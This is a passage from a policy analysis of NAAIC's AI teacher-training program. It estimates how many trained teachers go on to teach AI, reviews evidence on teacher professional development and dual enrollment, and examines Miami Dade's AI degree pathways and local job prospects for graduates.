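The hopeful completion rate is close to the 81% in aiEDU's fellowship, which paid its teachers, and the cautious teaching rate is close to the one Day of AI found in Colombia. None of the cautious assumptions is very pessimistic on its own, but together they leave only 120 of the 600 teachers teaching AI.

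Because the estimate multiplies the rates together, raising any one of them by half raises the final number by half. If 75% of the trained teachers in the cautious case taught AI, instead of 50%, they would reach 5,580 students. NAAIC could get the same gain by recruiting 300 more teachers, but it would probably be cheaper to help teachers who have already finished the training teach their first lesson.

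The table also overstates what the training achieves, because some of these teachers would have taught AI without it. Twarek reports that about 70% of computer science teachers already teach AI content and nearly 90% discuss its social and ethical effects with students. Training can still improve their lessons, but a count of teachers or students doesn't measure that. NAAIC may make more difference with CTE teachers, since presumably fewer of them already teach AI.

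### How many teachers get AI training

As of March 2026, 58% of US teachers had attended at least one training session on using AI in their work, twice the 29% of early 2024, according to *New $11M Effort Aims to Train Teachers in AI* (Langreo, 2026). More detailed figures from the same series of EdWeek Research Center surveys appear in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026) and *What Teacher PD on AI Should Look Like* (Education Week, 2024). In the table, the share of teachers with one session is 100% minus the shares for the other answers.

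| Survey | No training | One session | Several sessions | Ongoing training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 58% | not given | not given | 6% |
| Fall 2025 | 50% | 31% | 14% | 5% |
| February–March 2026 | 42% | 27% | 22% | 9% |

The growth since fall 2025 has been in repeated training. Other surveys have found lower totals. *AI Early Adopters* (Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues, 2026) cites a national figure of 55% for training provided by schools or districts, with only 2% of teachers calling theirs substantial. The American College of Education surveyed 694 teachers and found that 54% had received no training, according to The Educator's *America's AI edge stops at the classroom door, study finds* (September 2026).

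Much of this training wasn't very good, at least early on. In October 2024, 41% of the teachers who had received it rated it "poor" or "mediocre", and 18% rated it "good" or "excellent". Schools often begin with ways to save time, such as drafting emails to parents. A Connecticut principal told Heubeck that moving on to using AI in lessons had been harder.

More training also hasn't obviously led to more use. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that educators' use of AI held steady over the year to November 2026. This may be partly because use was already high. In Campos and Singleton's survey, 90% of principals said their teachers were using AI by June 2025, while about 64% said any staff had been trained.

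The most informative finding for NAAIC, from Dusseault and colleagues, is that only 19% of students say their teachers have trained them to use AI for schoolwork, although 62% use it for homework. High school students usually have several teachers, so if even half of the trained teachers had passed on what they learned, we would expect far more than 19% of students to have noticed. Most of the training was about teachers' own use of AI, so the finding shows how little of that kind of training reaches students, but it isn't a fair test of courses that prepare teachers to teach about AI.

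Richer districts are much more likely to train teachers on AI. In fall 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts did so, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones, according to K-12 Dive. Newer figures from Dusseault and colleagues are 87% for high-income districts and 62% for low-income ones. Both rates rose substantially, but the gap narrowed only from 28 points to 25. Schools with more students of color are also less likely to offer training. Child Trends, a research organization, cites federal data from December 2024 in which 58% of schools with the most students of color offered AI training, compared with 75% of those with the fewest.

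NAAIC could help teachers in poor districts because it recruits them directly, so they don't have to wait for their district to organize training. Campos and Singleton found that district size explained about 36% of the gap between poorer and richer public schools in how well they supported the use of AI. Small districts may lack the staff to arrange training, but their teachers can still take a free national course.

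Open enrollment tends to attract people who are already interested. In the February–March 2026 survey, 13% of teachers said they were not at all eager to learn about using AI in their teaching, and 24% were only slightly eager. Few of them are likely to volunteer for 50 hours of CompTIA training. NAAIC does not appear to have published which schools the teachers it trains come from. If it wants to narrow the gap between districts, it could reserve places for teachers in high-poverty and small districts.

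### What works in math and science

No large trial appears to have tested whether AI training for teachers helps their students. The best evidence on teacher training comes from math and science, where researchers have run many trials.

Lynch, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Strengthening the Research Base that Informs STEM Instructional Improvement Efforts*, combined the results of 95 training and curriculum programs. On average, the programs raised students' results by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Programs that combined training with classroom materials did better than those offering only one of the two, according to The Learning Professional's *Strength lies in combining curriculum with professional learning* (2020). Results were also stronger when programs did the following:

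- taught teachers to use particular curriculum materials
- improved their knowledge of the subject, of how to teach it or of how students learn
- included summer workshops
- brought teachers together afterwards to discuss problems they had met in class.

What teachers do during a course seems to matter more than the number of hours, which is not on this list. By this standard, aiEDU's course looks like the best designed of NAAIC's offerings because it includes classroom tasks between sessions.

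Lynch, Gonzalez and colleagues later analyzed 46 experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Experimental Evidence Linking Mathematics and Science Professional Development*, separating the effects on teachers from the effects on students. They found that training improved teachers' knowledge and classroom instruction by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. Programs that changed teaching more also raised student achievement more, but programs that added more to teachers' knowledge did not have significantly larger effects on students.

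This is awkward for a program that gives teachers credentials for passing knowledge tests, because a CompCert covers the outcome that had no clear link to student achievement. Knowledge could still matter. With only 46 experiments, the researchers could easily have missed a modest link, and a teacher who doesn't understand neural networks can't teach them. In Kappan, an education magazine, the researchers write that the most effective programs build knowledge that teachers can "directly use during instruction," which may explain the 2019 result that programs focused on knowledge did better. Learning how a model predicts the next word probably counts if the teacher also leaves with an activity that shows it to students.

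Coaching, in which an expert watches a teacher's lessons and gives feedback, is a more intensive way to change teaching. Kim Kefalas, who trains colleagues in a New Jersey district, told Langreo that these teachers would like someone to comment on their experiments with AI. But NAAIC could not afford much coaching. One hour a month for each of 600 teachers over a nine-month school year would take 5,400 hours, or between two and three full-time jobs. Teachers could comment on one another's lessons instead, as aiEDU's do, and NAAIC's community of practice could organize this at little cost.

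NAAIC can't assume its training will have the same 0.21 effect. Reviews of teacher training have found smaller effects on students as they have included more high-quality experiments, so the true figure for training alone may be lower. More importantly, math teachers have to teach math whether or not they attend a workshop, so the training only has to change how they teach it. Many of NAAIC's teachers have no AI course to teach, so the training first has to get them to teach AI at all. But students who would otherwise get no AI lessons could learn a lot from a few hours.

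### Studies of AI training since 2025

Recent studies of AI training have mostly asked teachers how they feel afterwards. In one of the larger studies, University of Cologne researchers followed nearly 300 German teachers through a four-week online certificate course. Ler reports in *Teacher Optimism on AI Is Dropping. The Reason Isn't the Technology* that the teachers felt much better prepared at the end and had a more realistic idea of what AI can do. The course's format is similar to that of NAAIC's summer courses, so the results are encouraging about the first few steps from teacher training to student learning. But the researchers only compared the same teachers' answers before and after the course.

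How teachers rate themselves is also a poor guide to what they know. Ler describes a 2026 study that tested teachers' AI literacy, asked them to rate it, and found that the two measures were only weakly related. Some teachers were confident but did badly on the test, and others did well but doubted themselves. A survey at the end of a course can't identify either group, and the overconfident teachers are the most likely to pass mistakes on to students. CompTIA's 25-question test is at least better than a survey in this respect.

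Zeid's NSF-funded program in Massachusetts is closer to NAAIC's work in its choice of teachers. In summer 2025 it gave 12 high school science and engineering teachers from seven districts a week of training in generative AI, followed by monthly meetings during the school year. Each teacher had to produce an action plan and lesson plans. *Engineering Tomorrow's AI-Powered STEM Teachers* (Zeid, 2026) reports that the teachers arrived skeptical and ended up "overwhelmingly integrating AI into their classrooms." This is promising because NAAIC probably loses the most people at the step from training to classroom use. But the finding rests on feedback from 12 volunteers, reported by the program's leader.

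None of these studies reports what students learned. Campos and Singleton cite the closest randomized evidence, a 2025 experiment on students' own use of AI. Some students got a chatbot tutor, and others got one with guardrails to discourage them from letting it do the work. The guardrails changed the effect on learning. Teachers who know how to set up AI use with such guardrails could therefore matter a good deal, but the experiment did not test whether a training course teaches them to do this.

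### CSTA's AI PD Weeks

NSF is also paying for a much more expensive kind of training. Its $11 million award to CSTA, made in spring 2026, funds AI PD Weeks, in which teachers attend summer workshops and then continue the program through the school year. NSF expects the project to train 2,500 to 3,000 teachers. The project began in six states (Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Minnesota, New Jersey and South Carolina), and CSTA plans to work in ten.

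CSTA's state chapters design the weeks, and teachers choose workshops that suit their grade and experience. Topics include the basics of machine learning, checking AI output for errors and bias, and deciding when AI is the right tool. In 2026, the weeks lasted five days in Indiana and South Carolina and three days in Iowa and Minnesota. Teachers can attend more sessions during the school year, and CSTA pays them stipends for 12 to 16 hours of these, roughly a third of the program's 35 to 50 hours.

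| | AI PD Weeks | NAAIC's high school program |
|---|---|---|
| NSF money | $11 million | $299,990 |
| Target | 2,500–3,000 K-12 teachers | At least 600 high school teachers |
| NSF money per teacher | $3,667–$4,400 | About $500 |
| Hours | 35–50 | From about 8 (Day of AI) to 56 (CompTIA's AI Fundamentals) |
| Follow-up | 12–16 paid hours | Community meetings and a newsletter |
| Research | Built into the award | None mentioned in the abstract |

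CSTA's design is closer to the teacher training that worked in math and science. It includes summer workshops, lesson planning and follow-up during the school year, and teachers get paid for their time. NAAIC offers some of the same things, but a teacher could finish CompTIA's course and have no further contact with other participants.

NAAIC's low cost per teacher is still a serious argument in its favor. At CSTA's cost per teacher, NAAIC's grant would train only 68 to 82 people. Even if all 82 then taught AI, NAAIC would produce more AI teachers per NSF dollar if more than 14% of its 600 teachers did the same. In the cautious case above, 20% do. This comparison leaves out spending by NAAIC's partners and counts a teacher who gives one borrowed lesson the same as one who designs a unit. NAAIC's advantage could disappear if CSTA's teachers teach twice as much AI or teach it much better.

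NSF gave another EAGER grant, for $299,709, to a national training week in data science and AI for high school teachers, with aiEDU among the collaborators. The grant is only $281 smaller than NAAIC's, so NSF could learn something useful by comparing what the two groups of teachers did afterwards.

CSTA's first results are good but limited. CSTA's *AI PD Weeks* reports 1,171 participating educators in summer 2026, including 418 in Indiana and 114 in Minnesota. That is already 39% to 47% of the target. Of the participants, 95% rated the training at least 8 out of 10, and 92% said they felt prepared to teach about AI. Their confidence in teaching it rose by 49%. aiEDU and Day of AI use the same kinds of measures, which have the same weakness here.

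The student numbers are as uncertain as NAAIC's. NSF expects 500,000 to 600,000 students to benefit, assuming each teacher reaches 200, and calls this estimate conservative. But a high school teacher with five classes of 30 has 150 students, and would need more than a year to reach 200 even if they taught AI in every class.

The research should be more useful. According to HigherGov's *AI PD Weeks*, which reproduces the award abstract, CSTA will collect assessments from before and after the training, surveys, participation records and examples of teaching materials. The materials are the best of this evidence because a real assignment shows that a teacher planned to teach something and how well they planned it. Twarek told Langreo that "there's not very much research" on how teachers bring AI into their lessons over time, and this study should fill part of that gap. But the abstract mentions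 neither a comparison group nor a test for students, so CSTA will probably be able to say whether its teachers taught AI but not how much their students learned.

### What NAAIC would have to measure

NAAIC could find out more than CSTA, even on a small budget. The simplest improvement would be to ask every teacher, including those who dropped out, what they had taught and to how many students four months after a course. Each teacher could also send in one assignment. NAAIC could then use real rates for finishing and teaching instead of assumed ones.

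Showing that the training affects students requires a comparison group. The summer 2026 courses are over, but for 2027 NAAIC could sign up teachers in spring and randomly assign them to train that summer or the following January. One of each teacher's classes would take the same short test in September and again in December. The questions should cover skills that matter outside any one course, such as finding the errors in a chatbot's answer or predicting where a model will go wrong. NAAIC's partners shouldn't write the test, because they would naturally base it on their own lessons.

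The number of teachers this would take depends mostly on how large an effect NAAIC expects. Suppose that each tested class has 25 students and that a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual level of statistical significance, the formula is:

Teachers in each group = 2 × (2.8 / effect)² × (0.2 + 0.8 / 25)

For an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, as in math and science, this gives about 83 teachers per group, or roughly 165 in all. NAAIC should be able to manage that many. Paying each teacher $100 to take part would cost $16,500, about 5% of the grant.

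Teachers who drop out, or who finish but teach no AI, have to stay in the calculation. If NAAIC removed them, it would be comparing its most motivated teachers with everyone on the waiting list. If only half of the trained teachers taught any AI, the average effect would fall to about 0.105, and the study would need about 660 teachers, more than the whole academy. Using the September scores to adjust for differences between classes would reduce the number of teachers needed, perhaps by a lot. Getting more teachers to teach the material would help just as much, and would be worth doing even without the study.

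## From a high school course to a college degree and a job

NAAIC hopes that students who take an AI course from a trained teacher and want a career in AI will earn some college credit while still in high school, go on to a two-year AI degree, and then find a job or transfer to a university. Florida is a good place to check how well this route works, because the state has its own sequence of high school AI courses and Miami Dade has AI degrees those students can enter.

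### Florida's high school courses

The state's sequence, AI Foundations, began when Orange County Public Schools approached the University of Florida after the university and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a $70 million AI partnership, and the district and the university drew up four CTE courses, K-12 Dive reported. Christina Gardner-McCune, one of AI4K12's founders, led the work, according to the University of Florida (2023).

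Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the four courses in a review of AI teaching in American schools. The credits come from the Florida Department of Education's 2022–23 framework, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Foundations*.

| Course | High school credits | What students do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence in the World | 0.5 | Study data, ethics and how AI systems make decisions |
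| Applications of Artificial Intelligence | 0.5 | Learn how people apply AI and build simple models |
| Procedural Programming | 1 | Write software |
| Foundations of Machine Learning | 1 | Program learning algorithms and train models on real data |

This is far more AI than a student would get from any of the ready-made lessons that NAAIC's partners offer. By the end, students should have a portfolio of machine learning projects. Teachers certified in computer science, business, engineering, technology education or high school math can teach all four courses without a certificate in AI. Many have presumably never studied AI, so training like NAAIC's could be very useful. Eight hours with Day of AI would not prepare someone to teach the machine learning course, but AI4K12's 13 weeks might come close.

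The 2022–23 framework is also dated. Students learn to identify types of neural network that were prominent before ChatGPT, and one standard gives natural language understanding and computer vision as examples of problems that are difficult for AI. That would be hard to defend to students who use chatbots every day. The state may have revised the standards since then.

Three districts piloted the courses, and 12 were due to offer them from August 2023. CSET found at least 19 high schools with an AI-specific CTE program, spread across four states. Thirteen of them were Florida schools that had adopted the sequence or planned to adopt it. In the other three states (Maryland, Georgia and California), individual districts wrote their own programs. Florida's sequence is easier to spread because any district in the state can use it. The Florida Department of Education still has AI Foundations and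 a middle school AI course on its draft list for 2026–27. No current count of schools or students was found.

CSET found that schools offering AI programs already had CTE programs in computer science, data science, cloud computing or cybersecurity, and so had suitable teachers. At least eight of the 19 were magnet schools, which draw students from a wide area to a special program. NAAIC's academy is for credentialed CTE and computer science teachers, so it may mostly help schools like these unless it seeks out others.

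### Earning college credit early

AI Foundations gives students high school credit. To get college credit as well, they need dual enrollment or a certification that the college accepts.

Public school students in Miami-Dade County can study AI for college credit at no cost, according to Miami Dade College. The University of Florida offers high school students a three-credit introduction to AI in which they build their own machine learning models. The course also counts as half a high school credit.

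Miami Dade College already had nearly 24,000 students taking dual enrollment classes in fall 2026, according to its *New Year, Strong Momentum*. The college estimates that this saves their families $17 million, or about $700 per student, but does not say how many of the students are studying AI.

One high school in the city already takes students most of the way along NAAIC's route. Miami Tech at Mater Innovation Academy is on a Miami Dade campus, and its first class graduated in 2026. Its students can earn an associate degree in cloud computing or mobile app programming before they leave, according to Miami Dade College (2026). Neither degree is in AI, but the school shows that a teenager can finish a two-year technical degree while still in high school.

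Students may also be able to earn credit through certifications. Miami Dade gives credit for some industry certifications, and its introductory Python course prepares students for a Knowledge Pillars exam. A student who passed that exam in high school might be able to skip the four-credit course. It is unclear whether Knowledge Pillars' newer AI credentials would earn any credit, and NAAIC's teachers ought to find out before recommending them.

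### Miami Dade's two-year degree

Miami Dade College started with one course, AI Thinking, which it tried out with 30 students in fall 2021. Around the same time, it won nearly $1 million from NSF to develop more courses, as described in the college's *MDC Receives Major Grant from National Science Foundation to Fund Artificial Intelligence*. It now offers a 60-credit associate degree in applied AI. The courses are listed in the college's *Applied Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for students starting in fall 2024.

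| Part of the degree | Credits | Courses |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18 | AI Thinking, machine learning, language processing, computer vision, AI applications, AI ethics |
| Other computing | 16 | Introduction to computers, Python, databases, cloud computing |
| Mathematics | 6 | College Algebra, Statistical Methods |
| General education | 12 | English, social science, humanities, natural science |
| Electives | 8 | For example, AI in business, AI in health care, robotics or cybersecurity |

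A full-time student finishes the degree in five terms. It requires no calculus, so it is open to many students who would not get into a traditional computer science program. Students who aren't ready for College Algebra have to take an earlier algebra course first. Broward College also offers the state's associate degree in applied AI, *Applied Artificial Intelligence, Associate of Science*, fully online, which helps students who live far from Miami.

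At the 2022–23 rate of $118.22 per credit for Florida residents, 60 credits cost $7,093 before financial aid.

The high school courses in AI Foundations overlap with AI Thinking, the Python course and the first machine learning course, which together make up 10 credits, or a sixth of the degree. Unless the college gives credit for the high school work, a student who has completed AI Foundations pays about $1,182 to repeat much of the material. The simplest solution would be for Miami Dade to let its partner high schools teach AI Thinking as a dual enrollment course.

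The associate degree had 600 students by the time the college announced its AI bachelor's, according to NBC6's *Florida's first Bachelor's degree in AI to be offered at Miami Dade*. *Artificial Intelligence Programs*, an undated presentation by Santos, one of the college's directors, puts enrollment across all the college's AI programs at more than 2,000. That is a large increase from one class of 30, but the total may include students on short certificates and students who have since left. No figures for graduates were found.

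### Continuing to a bachelor's degree

Students who want a bachelor's degree can stay at Miami Dade or transfer. The nearest public university is Florida International University (FIU), which has a degree in data science and AI. FIU's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* lists the entry requirements for Miami Dade students. The costs below are from Miami Dade College's *Baccalaureate Proposal Application*, its 2023 request for state permission to offer its own bachelor's.

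| | Miami Dade's AI bachelor's | FIU's data science and AI degree |
|---|---|---|
| Associate degree for entry | The AI degree or certain others | Associate in Arts, a general transfer degree |
| Mathematics | College Algebra and two statistics courses | Calculus 1 and 2, Calculus 3 or linear algebra, statistics, discrete mathematics |
| Physics | Not required | Physics with calculus, plus a lab |
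| Tuition and fees for 120 credits, 2022–23 | $14,595 | $24,668 |

A graduate of the two-year AI degree can enter Miami Dade's bachelor's without losing time. The proposal's plan for these students has 60 more credits, 15 of them in general education. For FIU, the same graduate would still need at least four more mathematics courses, one physics course, and the rest of the general education for an Associate in Arts. They would usually also need preparation beyond College Algebra before taking Calculus 1. FIU's prerequisites include the statistics and Python courses but not the AI courses.

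So a student has to choose between these routes before starting college, and a 17-year-old is unlikely to know that the two-year degree with "artificial intelligence" in its name prepares students poorly for the university's AI degree. A high school teacher who has been through NAAIC's academy could explain this in five minutes, which might save the student a year.

Both choices are defensible, since Miami Dade's degree is cheaper and concentrates on using AI, while FIU's students learn the mathematics behind it. In its proposal, Miami Dade also expects its bachelor's to prepare students for graduate study in AI. That seems optimistic for students who never take calculus or linear algebra, though the bachelor's program sheet, Miami Dade College's *Applied Artificial Intelligence*, allows more advanced mathematics as an elective.

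The consortium's other colleges have similar degree paths. Houston launched the first associate degree in AI in Texas and was the first community college in the country to offer a bachelor's in AI and robotics, according to New America. Staples's *MDC Creates Consortium To Expand AI Education Nationwide* reported that Maricopa had Arizona's first associate degree and certificate in AI and machine learning, and planned to add a bachelor's in fall 2025. All three colleges have thus chosen to build on a two-year AI degree with a four-year one, which may reflect demand from employers.

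### Does college credit in high school help?

The evidence here is much better than that on AI training for teachers. About 2.8 million US students took dual enrollment courses in 2023–24, 71% of them through community colleges, according to the Community College Research Center's *Dual Enrollment Fact Sheet* (2026).

Velasco, Fink and colleagues followed students nationwide who began dual enrollment in fall 2015, for up to four years after high school. These students were more likely to enter and finish college than students who had not taken part. The comparison doesn't account for earlier grades, as the Gates Foundation (2024) pointed out, and dual enrollment often attracts students who already plan to attend college. But studies that do account for students' backgrounds have also found benefits, even from a few courses.

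The strongest evidence comes from early college high schools, which school districts and colleges run jointly. Students can earn up to two years of college credit at little or no cost. Some of these schools had more applicants than places and held lotteries, so researchers could compare applicants who won a place with those who didn't. *Early College, Continued Success* (Song, Zeiser and colleagues, 2021) used 17 lotteries with 2,458 students in five states. Six years after they should have finished high school, the lottery winners were significantly more likely to have entered college and to have completed a degree. A federal review gave the study its highest rating.

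The credits themselves seem to matter. Education Week (2019) reported that they explained a large part of the effect on four-year degrees, and that the results did not differ significantly by sex, race or family income. These findings are a good argument for NAAIC to connect its high school courses to college credit. The 2026 grant does not pay for dual enrollment, although the $2 million award from 2024 was supposed to.

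But early college has not yet been shown to lead to better jobs. In *Evaluating the Longer Term Impact of Early College High Schools on Workforce Outcomes*, Song, Zeiser and colleagues (2024) surveyed people from the same lotteries 12 to 14 years after high school. They found no significant effect on any of the employment or financial outcomes they measured. An earlier analysis had estimated lifetime benefits of $57,682 per student, against a cost of about $3,820. The survey may have missed a modest gain, and some benefits could come later in people's careers. Still, the lack of a significant effect after so long is surprising.

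In Texas, however, dual enrollment students were earning 27% to 40% more by age 24 than students who had taken no advanced courses, according to the Community College Research Center. But these students chose their courses, so some of the difference probably comes from ability or motivation. The lottery study deserves more weight, and it suggests that a college place is a less reliable route to a good job than NAAIC assumes in its plan. What students study, and whether local employers want it, may matter more than starting college early.

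### Who gets left out

White students take dual enrollment courses at almost twice the rate of Black and Hispanic students. Students with disabilities and English learners are even less likely to take part. Some students may miss out because they learn too late that an 11th-grade college course has a 10th-grade prerequisite, FutureEd reported. In some places families have to pay fees, and many schools use placement tests of doubtful value to decide who may enroll. When Ohio dropped its testing requirement and added support, more Black and Hispanic students took part and the pass rate didn't change.

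Enrolling more students can do some harm if they then fail. A failed class can stay on a college transcript for years. *Course Failure in Dual Enrollment and the Impact on College-Going* (2026) analyzed records for about 1.74 million California high school students. Education Week (2026) reported that 17.1% of those who took dual enrollment failed at least one course, and that those who failed were more likely to be poor, male and Hispanic. The paper also found a higher risk for disadvantaged students, so an AI course for beginners should come with tutoring and early warnings.

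About 80% of dual enrollment students take their college courses at their own high school, usually from one of its teachers. Students who go to a college campus are less likely to pass but more likely to enroll at a community college afterwards. A NAAIC-trained teacher could combine some of the advantages of both settings by teaching the course at the high school and taking the class to visit the college's AI lab. The college would first have to approve the teacher as an instructor, and a CompCert is unlikely to be enough.

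### What community colleges say they need

The student also needs a nearby college with an AI program. In January 2026, community college staff met in Phoenix to discuss what stops colleges from starting one, as part of LEVEL UP AI, an NSF project to expand undergraduate AI teaching. The Computing Research Association published their recommendations in July. Besides time for faculty to learn, they identified these problems:

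- **Instructors:** colleges have to hire or retrain people with technical expertise, and may need to raise salaries to keep them.
- **Equipment:** students need computing hardware and software, and someone has to maintain it.
- **Curriculum:** colleges lack strong models for AI courses that match the first two years of a four-year degree.
- **Transfer:** colleges and universities need written agreements on which credits count, and advisers who know them.
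- **Administration:** many colleges have nobody to manage a federal grant once they win it.
- **Rules:** colleges need policies on privacy, cheating and the use of AI in coursework.

Only ten people took part, so the list is informed opinion, not survey evidence. But the difference between Miami Dade's two-year degree and FIU's entry requirements illustrates the transfer problem, even at the college that leads NAAIC. Other colleges are unlikely to be doing better. NAAIC's mentors and shared courses help with the instructor and curriculum problems, but its high school program doesn't address the other four.

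The authors believe that, with enough investment, every community college could offer an applied AI credential within five years. That may be achievable if a short certificate counts as a credential. Whether every college should offer one depends on what graduates can do with it.

### Jobs for two-year graduates

The consortium and its partners are confident about demand for AI skills. In Miami Dade College's *MDC and Intel Mark Five Years of AI Leadership*, an Intel vice president says that NAAIC gives students "practical AI skills needed for high-demand jobs." Miami Dade College (2026) lists AI among fields with "significant demand across Florida and the nation," but neither source gives a figure for that demand.

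It is also unclear what the jobs are. The Computing Research Association's report suggests applied AI technicians, prompt engineers and machine learning specialists, along with people to look after data, audit models and manage AI risks. Someone with a two-year degree could plausibly keep an AI system running in a hospital or factory, but a company seems much less likely to hire a 20-year-old to manage its AI risks. Broward College more modestly mentions entry-level work in AI development, data analysis and automation.

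No figures on where two-year AI graduates actually work were found for any of the three colleges. The best substitute is the labor market analysis in Miami Dade's proposal. It covers the bachelor's degree, but it uses the occupations that AI graduates of either kind would be likely to enter. The state projected 1,033 openings a year in the Miami area from 2021 to 2029:

| Occupation | Openings a year | Usual entry level, Florida | Usual entry level, US Bureau of Labor Statistics |
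|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers and testers | 686 | Bachelor's | Bachelor's |
| Other computer occupations | 146 | Some training after high school | Bachelor's |
| Computer programmers | 110 | Some training after high school | Bachelor's |
| Database administrators and architects | 82 | Associate | Bachelor's |
| Data scientists and similar | 10 | Bachelor's | Bachelor's |

About a third of these openings (roughly 337 a year) are in occupations that people can usually enter with an associate degree or less under Florida's classification, but none are under the federal one. Individual employers may be more flexible than either classification, but a two-year graduate will often compete with people who have a bachelor's degree.

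The college's case for unmet demand is weaker than it looks. It set the supply of graduates at zero because no local university had awarded a degree classified as "artificial intelligence." But it counted all openings for software developers, programmers and database administrators as demand. Computer science graduates also apply for those jobs, so a fair comparison would count them as supply.

The average salary of $94,815 is also a little high. The college gave the five occupations equal weight, although there were 5,894 developers and testers and only 81 data scientists. Weighting by the number of jobs gives about $88,700. Both figures are averages for workers of all ages, yet the college projected *starting* salaries of $84,020 for its first bachelor's graduates, and two-year graduates should expect less.

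The college found only 100 job postings with AI in the title in South Florida over 20 months in 2021 and 2022, or five a month. The true number of AI openings was higher because, according to the proposal, most AI work goes under older titles such as software engineer or data analyst. But 600 students were soon enrolled in the associate degree, too many for all of them to get jobs as "AI analysts."

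### Is AI taking over entry-level work?

Miami Dade collected most of these figures in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Since then, AI has become good at much of what a new technician would do, such as writing a short Python program, cleaning up a spreadsheet or querying a database. Students in the two-year degree spend many of their credits learning these skills.

AI can hurt new graduates even if employers don't fire anyone. Only about 333 of the 1,033 projected openings a year came from growth. The other 700 were to replace people who retire, change occupation or leave for other reasons. If a company's remaining programmers can do more with AI, it can leave some of those positions empty, and beginners will be affected first. Forecasts for programmers already differed in 2022, when the state projected 12% growth by 2029 and Lightcast, a labor market data company, expected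 none.

The outcome could be better than this, because cheaper software might lead companies to order much more of it, and someone has to check what the AI produces. But checking is often harder than writing a first draft, and companies usually give it to experienced staff. A beginner who can't get the first job has no way to gain that experience. New America's interviews with community college students in AI programs pointed to the value of work-based learning, which probably matters more now. Internships would help these students more than another certificate would.

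NAAIC's supporters can reply that most of its students will never apply for a job in AI, and that AI skills are useful in almost any occupation. This is a stronger argument than the one about high-demand AI jobs. In an April 2025 study quoted by the Florida AI Task Force, 57% of respondents reported difficulty hiring people with AI skills, which need not mean people with AI degrees. The Computing Research Association's report gives examples from courses community colleges already teach, including diagnostic software for car mechanics, machine learning tools in health care and robotics in manufacturing. SREB, the southern education board, is taking this approach in high schools by adding AI units to existing CTE courses. Students learn about AI "while they're understanding how it's used in that industry," an SREB staff member told Education Week (2025).

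Miami Dade's own work with employers also supports this. According to Santos, the college has trained more than 500 county employees and more than 300 professionals from various industries in AI. Their employers evidently value AI skills, but they have also found that they can teach these skills to existing staff, which reduces their need to hire AI graduates. This matters less for a new nurse or mechanic who knows some AI, because employers still need nurses and mechanics.

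Most of the students NAAIC's teachers reach, then, would probably do best to train for a particular occupation and add some AI coursework. Miami Dade already offers a suitable nine-credit certificate, AI Awareness, which would cost about $1,064 at the 2022–23 rate. Students who want to build AI systems should plan on a bachelor's degree from the start and treat the two-year degree as the first half. Before enrolling, those who want to stop after two years should ask the college where last year's graduates are working.
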